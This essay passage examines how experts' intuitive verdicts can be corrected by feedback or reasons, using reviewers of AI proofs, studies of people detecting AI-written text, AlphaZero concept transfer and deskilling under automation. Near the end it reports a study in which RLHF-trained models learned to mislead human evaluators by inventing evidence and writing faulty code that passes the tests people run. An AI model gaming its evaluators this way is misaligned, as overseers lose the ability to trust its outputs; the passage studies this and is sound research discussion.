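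An advantage of relying on records is that nobody needs to understand how the expert judges. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg used records of 29 clinicians' judgements, made from personality tests, about whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that predicted that clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that a formula is consistent, whereas people judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula also copies its clinician's mistakes, such as giving too much weight to one scale, and nothing in the procedure would lead the clinician to reconsider them.

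### Retraining the judge

Feedback can change how the expert judges. Kahneman and Klein think that people with enough experience and quick feedback are good at finding simple, valid cues without being told what the cues are.

Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. Similarly, if a journal dropped every paper that a reviewer of proofs disliked without checking it further, she would never find out which ones were sound.

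Kahneman's experience in the army suggests another limitation. He learned from the statistics that the assessments were bad overall, but not what had misled him about any particular candidate. He therefore had little to help him judge the next one better.

Individual feedback gives the reviewer a reason of a kind. If a reliable source tells her that a proof she rejected is sound, she should give up that verdict, but she still doesn't know why she was wrong. If she judges the next proof more accurately, that is because practice has changed how she responds, and she may not have considered anything new about that proof.

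### Giving the judge a reason

A *defeater* is a reason to give up a verdict. Philosophers, following John Pollock, distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the verdict is false. The colleague offers one when he points to a lemma that makes the disputed step valid. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that whatever prompted the verdict is no sign of its truth. He offers one by telling her that the clumsy prose has put her off. She then needs to look at the step again, though it may still be wrong.

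A puzzle shows how a rebutting defeater works. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half the students at top American universities get this wrong, and about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones, because many of them never check. Someone who follows the check will drop her first answer, however she arrived at it.

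Experts have a harder time finding undercutting defeaters for themselves. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people, even experts, are skilled at identifying the basis of their own judgements. Someone who has compared many of an expert's verdicts may be better able to notice what is misleading her, so a record of her verdicts can provide reasons as well as substitute for them.

Stating a reason against an intuitive verdict is not always enough to correct it. In a 1969 study, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked statisticians and other experts on research methods how many people an experiment should include. The experts chose badly when they relied on intuition, although two of them had written statistics textbooks and all surely knew the relevant rules. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate the number instead.

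A critic can make a reason easier to grasp by using *contrast cases*, which are alike except in one respect. Suppose he gives a reviewer the same argument twice, some weeks apart, once in clumsy notation and once in clean. If she rejects only the clumsy version, she can't defend both verdicts, and the comparison shows her where to look for the mistake. He could also point out something she has missed by showing her two inequalities that differ only in whether a constant depends on *n*.

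A critic can also ask an expert to look again, as people do when they discuss art. In *Rich Perceptual Content and Aesthetic Properties*, Dustin Stokes gives the example of someone in a gallery who says "Look how balanced this piece is". The speaker is directing his companion's attention, and she has to see the balance for herself. He isn't asking her to take his word for it, and he has no rule from which she could deduce that the picture is balanced. According to *Aesthetic Knowledge*, a person learns from criticism, rather than merely being influenced by it, when it helps her appreciate a work for the features that make it worth appreciating. If she admires a picture only because a famous critic does, she hasn't learned anything about it in this sense.

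Alva Noë gives such remarks a larger role. According to Sachs's review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, he holds that criticism is part of what makes aesthetic experience what it is, and doesn't just come afterwards. In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, Noë also proposes that concepts and the bodily skills used in perceiving are both "skills of access". On this view, learning the concept of balance gives someone access to something in the picture, much as moving to better light would. She needn't first make a judgement that governs what she sees. If Noë is right, an expert can take up a critic's remark without going back to following rules.

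An expert who cannot find the fault in her verdict may still be able to recognise it when someone else points it out. Two examples from Kahneman and Klein give this some support. They say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, although weaker players could see the point once someone led them through it. Similarly, in a test of creativity, few people can quickly find a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but nearly everyone accepts *sky* when they hear it.

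A reviewer who takes a second look risks seeing whatever the critic suggests. In experiments on *anchoring*, researchers ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than a given figure, then ask for their own estimate. Kahneman and Klein would expect estimates to be about $35,000 higher when the first figure is $100,000 than when it is $30,000. People affected in this way confidently deny it. A supervisor's remark could similarly influence a reviewer's second look without giving her any reason to change her verdict.

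### A reviewer of AI proofs

A reason might achieve something that discounting can't, as this invented example shows. A reviewer reads 200 proofs written by an AI system, 100 flawed and 100 sound. She goes by her first impression and flags 80 of the flawed proofs and 30 of the sound ones, so her *hit rate* is 80 per cent and her *false-alarm rate* is 30 per cent.

Psychologists use a measure called *d′* ("d-prime") to separate how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how ready she is to raise the alarm. It assumes that every proof arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she flags a proof if her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Flawed proofs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, *d′* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

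d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0, higher proportions above 0 and lower ones below. For this reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so *d′* is about 1.37. Someone only guessing would score 0.

Her supervisor wants fewer false alarms. He asks her to rate how suspicious she is of each proof and acts only on her stronger suspicions, setting the cutoff so that only 10 sound proofs are still flagged. This raises the threshold but doesn't make her better at telling good proofs from bad, so *d′* stays the same. Since z(0.10) is −1.282, the new hit rate must have a *z* of 1.366 − 1.282, or 0.084, which corresponds to about 53 per cent. This removes 20 false alarms, but he now misses 27 flaws that she had caught. If she had only said "flawed" or "sound", he would have had to ignore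 two thirds of her flags at random to get down to 10 false alarms, and would have kept only about 27 of the 80 flaws she had found.

Suppose instead that he examines her false alarms and notices that most have clumsy notation. He tells her this, and she looks at the proofs again. This time she flags 75 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones.

| What happens | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs flagged | d′ |
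|---|---|---|---|
| She goes by her first impression | 80 | 30 | 1.37 |
| He acts only on her stronger suspicions | 53 | 10 | 1.37 |
| She looks again after hearing about the notation | 75 | 10 | 1.96 |

With the same number of false alarms, she now catches 22 more flaws than he did by discounting her verdicts. She can't have done this just by becoming more cautious, because that would have made her miss many more flaws. She does now miss five that she used to catch. Perhaps those proofs were clumsy as well as flawed, and she had originally been right about them for the wrong reason, or perhaps she overcorrected.

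The improvement would matter in practice, but her flags would still be unreliable where few proofs are flawed. If one proof in ten were flawed, looking again would raise the share of her flags that were correct from about 23 per cent to about 45 per cent, so more than half would still be mistaken.

### How to tell a reason from training

These numbers don't prove that a reason improved her judgement. If the supervisor had only said "right" or "wrong" after each of several hundred proofs, her response to clumsy notation might have faded without her thinking about it. A second reading might also have helped without any remark from him, since most of the chess players in earlier experiments chose better moves when they had more time. To find out, researchers would have to compare reviewers who heard about the notation with others who were told only "right" or "wrong", and with others who read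 the proofs twice. They would also need more proofs, because even if the second set of 200 were new, chance alone would produce a change in *d′* this large about one time in twenty.

A quick change in a reviewer's verdicts would be some evidence that she is responding to a reason. She can act on a reason in her next verdict, while feedback on single proofs will usually need many cases to reveal that notation is the problem. But speed isn't decisive, because anchoring also shifts judgements immediately, and the statisticians who misjudged sample sizes had known the relevant reasons for years without any effect on their intuitions.

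The reviewer's response to new cases would tell us more. If she has understood why clumsy notation is an unreliable sign of a bad proof, she should also be wary of being put off by awkward English, even if no proof in the first set contained any. A trained habit can also spread to new cases, so the best test is a case where understanding and habit would lead to different verdicts. The supervisor could tell her that the next proofs come from human students, whose clumsy notation often does go with confused thinking. If she understood the original reason, she could start taking notation seriously again at once, whereas a reviewer whose habits had changed only through feedback would need new feedback to change them back.

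Finally, she might reply, "In this proof the notation isn't just ugly. The letter *C* stands for two different constants, and the bound fails for the second one." She would then be disputing whether the supervisor's reason applies here, which she could not do if his remark had merely altered her reactions. But people can fluently explain choices they never made, so he should check that her verdict depends on her answer. If he shows her that the two constants are equal, she should withdraw the objection or find a better one.

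Nurses may provide a real example of the difference between feedback and reasons. After the interviews with neonatal nurses, Beth Crandall and a colleague confirmed the signs of infection with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a programme to teach those signs to new staff. New nurses could then be told what experienced nurses had learned from years of cases. Kahneman and Klein say that the programme spread widely among nurses, but they don't give figures for how much it improved their judgement.

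### Whether criticism reaches what guided her

On Joseph Rouse's view, the reviewer's verdict can be open to criticism whether or not concepts were operating when she reached it, as long as it is subject to conceptual assessment. Similarly, someone is playing chess only if her moves can be assessed against an understanding of what is legal, what counts as a threat and what wins the game. This holds even if nobody can describe the pattern that prompted a particular move.

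Rouse requires that a performance be responsive to assessment as well as open to it, since we can also assess the moves of a chess program. The reviewer is responsive in this way if she changes her verdict because she accepts the point about notation. So the evidence that would distinguish a reason from training is also evidence about whether Rouse's account applies to her.

Dreyfus would again reply that such assessment covers only the coarse features of a performance. The supervisor can tell the reviewer that a step is valid, but both may be unable to assess the fine sensitivities that made the reviewer stop there.

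The notation example shows that this reply is too strong. The reviewer didn't know that clumsy notation influenced her, and the supervisor discovered it by comparing her verdicts. But he discovered only one influence, and only because he knew which proofs were sound. Neither of them could explain most of what enabled her to catch 75 flaws. Criticism doesn't require a complete explanation, however, because the supervisor needs to find only the sensitivity that causes her mistakes.

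Rouse also questions the contrast between concepts and skills on which the reply depends. According to Sachs's review, Rouse thinks that conceptual understanding consists partly of perceptual and practical skills, which build on the ones Dreyfus describes. Absorbed coping already has a point and can go well or badly. On this view, when the supervisor's remark changes what the reviewer notices, one skilled activity affects another, which is less puzzling than abstract thought changing an unrelated skill. Sachs considered this the most promising way to resolve the debate.

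### Deliberation without rules

Dreyfus didn't think that experts should always go with their first impression. In *Mind over Machine*, he and his brother used the term *deliberative rationality* for the way an expert deliberates when she is unsure. As Dreyfus and Rousse describe it, her situation is like ones she has met before, and she stays involved in it while she deliberates. In an article on medical expertise, Dreyfus explains that experts deliberate, when they have time, to improve their intuition, not replace it. He adds that the best way to avoid mistakes is to take responsibility for them when they happen, rather than try to prevent them with foolproof rules.

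For the number theorist, this would mean asking which earlier proofs the current one resembles, and whether it differs from them in a way that matters. She would then look at the inequality again and trust what she saw. This is much like the request in the gallery, except that she makes it to herself.

*Two Forms of Deliberation* criticises Dreyfus for treating all deliberation as detached reasoning or the application of rules. If he were right, people would be either absorbed or completely detached, and it would be hard to see how they could be accountable for their skilled responses. The criticism is fair as applied to what Dreyfus wrote against McDowell, but it applies less to *Mind over Machine*, which describes deliberative rationality, a kind of deliberation that is neither absorbed nor rule-bound.

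However, Dreyfus can't easily use this to defend his whole position. He claimed that the actions of a practically wise person are "not in the space of reasons at all". If the number theorist gives up her intuition because she realises that this proof differs from the earlier ones, she seems to be giving it up for a reason. Dreyfus could say that the comparison merely causes a better intuition, but then it is unclear why she should prefer the new one, other than that it came later.

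Deliberative rationality starts when an expert feels unsure, or when what Dreyfus calls an alarm signal interrupts her, but some of the worst intuitions feel certain. Kahneman had no doubts about his predictions for officer candidates. So experts need other people to criticise them, or at least a routine that doesn't depend on feeling doubt. In one such routine, Klein's *premortem*, team members imagine before a project starts that it has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. The method relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when they take an outcome as certain. A reviewer could adapt it by supposing that her objection has turned out to be wrong and writing down the most likely explanation, which might be that the notation annoyed her.

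### Whether the experience itself can be irrational

The philosopher Susanna Siegel takes a more radical view. She thinks that experiences themselves can be rational or irrational, as well as the verdicts people base on them. She defended this view in her 2017 book *The Rationality of Perception* and summarises it in *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception*.

In one of her examples, Jill suspects and fears, without good grounds, that Jack is angry. Because of this, his face looks angry to her when she sees him. If she becomes more convinced as a result, her suspicion has ended up supporting itself. Siegel (2018) calls such an experience *hijacked*, meaning that the person's prior outlook has had too much influence on it and the scene in front of her too little. Her argument is roughly this:

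1. An inference is bad if it starts from an unjustified belief, or if its starting point doesn't properly support its conclusion.
2. Some experiences are the conclusions of inferences, even though the person isn't aware of inferring anything.
3. So an experience can be irrational in the way that a badly inferred belief is, and it then gives less support to beliefs based on it.

Siegel doesn't blame Jill. Someone can do her best with a logic puzzle and still reason badly, and we can call her reasoning poor without blaming her.

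If a reviewer is convinced on poor grounds that AI proofs are shoddy, that conviction may make a sound step look wrong to her. On Siegel's view, the step's looking wrong then gives her less reason to reject it than it would give an unprejudiced reader, even if she doesn't know she is prejudiced. The case is less clear if the step looks wrong to her because its notation is clumsy. She may have learned from human authors that clumsy notation often goes with mistakes, in which case her expectation was well founded when she formed it.

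Pautz (2018), in *The Arationality of Perception*, objects with a thought experiment. Someone irrationally expects to see a tomato on a table, and her expectation causes a perfect hallucination of one. After thirty seconds, a scientist takes control of her brain and sustains the hallucination in place of her expectation. Her experience doesn't change, and she learns nothing new. But on Siegel's view, her belief that there is a tomato becomes rational when the scientist takes over. Pautz finds this plainly false, because he thinks that what a person is justified in believing can change only if something available to her changes. He thinks people with hijacked experiences believe rationally but lack knowledge, because their beliefs are unsafe.

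McDowell also stops short of Siegel's conclusion, although he holds that experience is conceptual. Siegel describes a vain performer, Vivek, to whom the faces in every audience look neutral or pleased. In McDowell's view, Vivek seems to himself to be in a position to know what the faces express. He is mistaken about that but not irrational, so he can rationally believe his eyes. Siegel answers in *Replies to Brewer, Gupta, and McDowell* that Vivek could perhaps reach a rational belief by arguing from his usual ability to tell what faces express. But people normally just believe what they see, and she thinks Vivek's experience gives him no good reason to do so.

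Pautz's objection is persuasive about what the reviewer should think before anyone has spoken to her, since she can't take account of an influence she has no way of suspecting. But a supervisor can criticise her verdict without settling whether Pautz or Siegel is right. On Pautz's view, the supervisor's remark about the notation removes support that her verdict really had, while on Siegel's view it lets her discover that the support was weak from the start. Both philosophers can agree that, once she has heard the remark, she should stop relying on her first impression and look again.

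It matters more whether such influences affect what people see at all. Stokes, in a review also called *The Rationality of Perception*, complains that Siegel often assumes they do, although psychologists still dispute it. An anxious speaker who decides her audience is bored may see the same faces as a calm speaker would, and only judge them differently. If notation affects only the reviewer's judgement, a sound step may stop seeming wrong as soon as she attends to the argument. If it affects how the step looks to her, the step may keep looking wrong after she accepts that it is right, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion keep looking unequal. She could still correct her verdict, but she would have to do so again for every clumsy proof she read.

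## Experts' intuitive verdicts on AI outputs

The reviewer who disliked clumsy notation was an invented example. Researchers testing real people's verdicts on AI outputs often ask them whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. This verdict can come as suddenly as the number theorist's, and experimenters can score it because they know where each text came from. But she can find out whether a step is valid by studying it, whereas nobody can prove who wrote a paragraph by rereading it, and this difference affects how far reasons can correct each verdict.

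### How well people recognise AI text

Most people are bad at recognising AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-descriptions written by people and by language models that predate ChatGPT. They were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. With texts by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, untrained people did no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent. With poems, readers did slightly worse than chance, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Teachers of English as a second language classified 61 per cent of essays correctly, and 67 per cent after a little exposure and self-training, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024).

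Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found people who do much better. They hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and an AI system wrote the other half to match the titles and subtitles of the first. Without being told which answers were right, the readers labelled each article as human-written or AI-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their verdict in a paragraph.

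Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 56.7 per cent of the articles by GPT-4o (the August 2024 version). They also wrongly flagged about 52 per cent of the human articles, so they were practically guessing. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing or editing caught 92.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 per cent. Yet both groups were confident, with average confidence ratings of 4.03 and 4.39.

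The five experts then judged four more batches of 60 articles. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each expert caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to avoid known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
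| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

Over all 300 articles, the majority was wrong only once.

Experience with chatbots doesn't guarantee skill at detecting AI text, so Russell and colleagues are too broad in concluding that people who frequently use chatbots for writing are good detectors. They found their first expert among five initial readers, then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds. Five of the ten failed a short trial, and another failed the full batch, which required at least 54 right answers out of 60. The figures for GPT-4o therefore partly reflect how the experts were chosen, and only the other four batches are a fair test of their skill. The trial used especially hard articles,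 so some who failed it may still have been better than most people. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes research in which seeing more AI content online didn't help people detect it, and may have made it look more human.

### Whether the cues that experts name do the work

The experts gave specific explanations. About 53 per cent of them mentioned vocabulary, such as AI's frequent use of "testament" and "crucial". About 36 per cent mentioned sentence structure, such as frequent lists of exactly three things, and around a quarter mentioned grammar or originality. One expert noticed that AI articles kept using the same names; 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of the Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah.

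The other four readers also gave reasons, but worse ones. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically.

The experts had therefore picked out better signs, but those signs may not have produced their verdicts. Someone can recognise a text first and look for the evidence afterwards.

The final batch was partly a test of this. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who was following the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught at least 26 of the 30 articles. When the experts were right, they mentioned vocabulary 42 per cent of the time, down from 57 per cent with ordinary o1-pro articles, so the instructions had some effect. But o1-pro hadn't removed every clue. For example,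 it gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human writers do.

The researchers also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to label the articles. It identified at least 80 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first four batches but only one of the 30 in the last. The experts who had supplied the guidebook did far better, so they were using something that it left out or that GPT-4o couldn't apply. The latter is plausible because a written description of originality may not help a reader who can't already recognise it. Either way, the result fits the Dreyfus brothers' claim that programs built from experts' supposed rules never matched the experts.

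The experts' mistakes are better evidence that some of the cues they named guided them. Expert 3 did well with GPT-4o and Claude but caught only five of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the final 30. This expert took the contractions and colloquial phrases in o1-pro's articles as signs of a human author. None of Expert 3's explanations mentioned formality in the second and third batches, but 67 per cent did in the fourth and 83 per cent in the fifth. Since this reason appeared together with the mistakes, it probably guided the expert's verdicts. Similarly, Expert 2 relied heavily on overused words but didn't know which words Claude overuses, and did worse with Claude than with any other model.

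A critic could have offered Expert 3 an undercutting defeater by pointing out that o1-pro also uses slang. The study doesn't show whether this would have helped, because the experts received no feedback. Expert 3 might have stopped trusting informality without finding another cue to replace it. But the other experts' cues still worked, so there were useful cues for Expert 3 to learn.

A more direct test would change one cue in a text and nothing else. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, did this with AI systems acting as detectors. In 9.5 per cent of its explanations of wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it must be older than language models. The researchers then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on who had written the prose, no more than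 when they reran the same prompt. The dates seem to have had little influence on its verdicts, although it cited them as evidence. Researchers could test human experts in the same way by replacing every "Emily" or every "crucial" in a text.

### What feedback changes

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether people get better at telling AI text from human text if they learn the right answer immediately after each attempt. The 254 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, most of them university-educated. Each saw 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a Czech text, and GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) had written the other. Participants said which passage a person had written, which was easier to read, and how confident they were, from 1 to 7.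 One group found out after every pair whether they had been right, and the other only at the end. Nobody told either group what to look for.

People who got feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of being right rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, which would more than double them from the first pair to the last. The other group didn't improve. How often participants used AI made no difference in either group, although they weren't asked separately about using it for writing.

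Feedback barely changed people's average confidence (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without). But when people without feedback chose the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate, although confidence still didn't predict accuracy in a statistically reliable way across the whole scale.

Many participants started out assuming that the more readable passage was the human one, but in about 70 per cent of pairs they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when the human passage seemed more readable. With feedback, the odds were a little over three times as high, so participants were relying on the assumption less but hadn't given it up.

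The researchers told participants only which passage was human, which seems to be training rather than rational criticism. But some participants may have supplied the criticism themselves. Someone who chose the smoother passage three times and was wrong each time might think, "Smooth doesn't mean human." She would then have found an undercutting defeater for herself. Others may have found smooth passages less and less convincing without noticing why. Milička and colleagues deliberately allowed for both, so their results can't show how many people learned in each way.

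In the group without feedback, several people were consistently wrong. A few low scores could be bad luck, but Milička and colleagues think these people were probably following a mistaken strategy. If so, they could tell the texts apart to some extent but attached the wrong labels, since someone who can't distinguish the texts at all should be right about half the time. They might improve immediately if told they had the signs backwards, while someone who was guessing would need to learn what to look for.

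Telling people the cues in advance may not be enough. Milička and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, who gave some people written advice about which cues were useful and showed others examples of GPT-3's writing. Only the training with examples reliably improved accuracy. Dreyfus would expect people to learn more from cases than from rules, but the examples came with explanations of the relevant cues, so these participants were given reasons too.

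### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

The participants in these studies learned to recognise something about AI outputs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether experts could also learn something new about their own subject from an AI system. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. The researchers searched its internal mathematical representations for concepts that were new to human chess but that people could learn. They didn't have to know in advance what these concepts were.

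The researchers then chose chess positions that illustrated the concepts and gave them to four grandmasters. The players first tried to find the best moves on their own, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried more positions. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's moves, although nobody gave them a verbal rule. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also discusses a case in which the learning failed.

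With four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The players may have done better partly because they had warmed up or realised the answers would be unusual moves. To rule this out, researchers could give other grandmasters equally surprising AlphaZero moves that have no concept in common. It would also be useful to know whether the players later used the ideas in their own games.

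If the players did learn the concepts, they extended their intuition without a rule. This fits the Dreyfus model, in which experts improve by meeting more cases. But the players could follow AlphaZero's moves and see what these achieved, whereas Milička's participants were just told "right" or "wrong". A player who did this could think "that kind of plan" and look for it in the next position, so McDowell could say she had acquired a demonstrative concept. She might also have put the idea into words for herself.

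The players had good reason to take AlphaZero's moves seriously before they understood them, because the program was stronger than they were. They relied on its record when deciding what to study, but they could then see for themselves why a move was good. A mathematician could treat a surprising AI proof the same way if the system had a good enough record, and she could also check every step of the proof.

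### When training changes the outputs

Experts' cues can stop working even if their skill stays the same. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people with postgraduate training in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same. Twenty-eight of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

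At first, the trained readers preferred the AI excerpt to the human one for writing quality in only about 27 per cent of comparisons, judging by the odds ratio that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. The researchers then *fine-tuned* ChatGPT, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time. After this, the trained readers preferred the AI excerpt for writing quality in about 58 per cent of comparisons and for its likeness to the author's style in about 74 per cent. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3 per cent of the new ones.

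Before fine-tuning, the trained readers were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently the AI detector Pangram classified it as AI-written. After fine-tuning, this connection largely disappeared. This gives some support to the view that the readers had never been judging quality and had only marked down whatever sounded like AI. But clichés partly explained the connection, and a cliché is a fault whoever wrote it. A reader who objects to clichés and stops objecting when they are gone is responding to a good reason. However, clichés and other measured features of style explained only about 16 per cent of the connection, so most of what the readers disliked remains unidentified.

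Nobody has a list of correct verdicts on literary quality. The trained readers agreed with each other moderately well, and more than the general readers did, but their agreement could reflect a shared prejudice. A record of their verdicts would show how often other experts shared their taste, but not how often they were right. Reasons allow criticism that such a record doesn't, because one reader can point to a phrase and ask another whether it is really stale.

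Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained two small language models from 2023 to produce outputs that people would approve of, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing computer programs. After the training, people who had three to ten minutes to check an output were more likely to approve it, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks. They accepted wrong answers about the passages 24 percentage points more often, and faulty programs 18 points more often. The question-answering model had learned to invent or select evidence for its answers, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to run.

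These models are old, and the evaluators had little time, so we can't infer from the figures how often a 2026 system would mislead a specialist. But the same kinds of mistake appear in later research. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people treated fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Like the reviewer who disliked clumsy notation, these people relied on an unreliable cue, but theirs made them too lenient. Lenient mistakes may be harder to correct, because someone who has approved a proof has little reason to look at it again.

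### When experts lose practice

An expert's skill may change once an AI system starts doing part of the work. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Gan and Gan (2026) describe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The doctors in the study worked at centres that had introduced an AI system to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their adenoma detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before the system was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

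This is a drop of about a fifth in something very like an intuitive verdict, since the doctor has to notice that a patch of tissue looks wrong. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Gan and Gan point out that the patients may have differed, or that the doctors may have tried less hard when the AI was off. Reduced effort would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but no better for the patient.

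Rational criticism is little use when nobody notices a growth, because there is no verdict to question. A doctor's track record also becomes misleading if her skill fades. A hospital that knew only how well she did before the AI system arrived would overestimate how well she would do if the system failed.

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why an organisation might allow this to happen. An automated checker and skilled staff can both catch errors, but as the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In one illustration, an organisation with a modest checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organisation catches 99.3 per cent while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when it fails, because staff no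 longer practise. These numbers were chosen to illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for any real organisation.

Learners may have more to lose. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people learn to prove theorems by trying, failing and revising, and that reading finished proofs is no substitute. They cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to a generative AI tool did better than their peers while they had it and worse without it. If young mathematicians mainly check AI proofs, they may never develop the number theorist's sense that something is wrong. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves already had years of practice and tried the positions themselves first, so they are not a counterexample.

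Mitchell and colleagues use "intuition rust" for the way judgement weakens when people rely on AI. They recommend that organisations take deliberate steps to preserve skill, and other professions already do this. Gan and Gan report that American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A journal could similarly require its reviewers to judge some proofs without AI, including a few with planted errors. Reviewers who use AI should record their own verdict before they see the system's, because people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it first.

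### When a reason can still correct a verdict

Experts may not have long to learn what is wrong with a particular model's outputs. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time between changes at the top of its capabilities index was seven weeks. Some old cues still work on a new model. Four of Russell's experts had never used Claude, and three of them identified at least 29 of its 30 articles as AI-generated. But Expert 3's cues failed as soon as o1-pro appeared, and without feedback this expert had no way of knowing that they had failed.

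An expert's record is hard to rely on when the models keep changing. Suppose the number theorist's colleague wants to know how often she objects to sound proofs by a new system. If the true rate is about 10 per cent, he needs her verdicts on roughly 140 sound proofs to estimate it to within five percentage points. Someone also has to confirm that those proofs are sound. At three hours each, this would take 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks, and a newer system would probably be leading by then.

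Lean could make this quicker. She could give her first impressions of written proofs that already have a Lean version, then compare those impressions with Lean's results. But if all the published Lean versions pass, the comparison will reveal only her false alarms. Her colleague would also need flawed proofs to find out how many flaws she catches. He could plant errors himself, but they might not resemble the ones a new system makes.

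A reason about the proof itself doesn't go out of date in this way. If an earlier lemma supplies the condition she thought was missing, it does so whether a student or the latest AI system wrote the proof. A new system may make her hunches less reliable, but she and her colleague can still settle whether the inequality holds. Experts can also check whether a quotation in an article is false or a program gives the wrong answer, whichever system produced it. A reason of this kind can correct an expert's verdict as long as the expert can understand it and someone has time to find it.

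Reasons about authorship are more fragile. The word "testament" suggests that an AI system wrote an article only because some systems use the word more often than people do. If that changes, the reason fails even though the article is the same, so anyone who argues from such cues relies on an up-to-date record of how people and models write. A critic can still give a conclusive reason from outside the text, for example by showing that the article was printed in 2015.

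If an expert says that a text seems artificial but can't say why, her colleague has much less to discuss with her. He can ask what she noticed, and sometimes she will find a cue that he can check. Otherwise he has to rely on her record of judging text from similar models or, if she has no such record, look for an independent check. Other experts can provide that check if they attend to different things. The five experts in Russell's study did, which helps to explain why their majority verdict was much more accurate than some of their individual verdicts.

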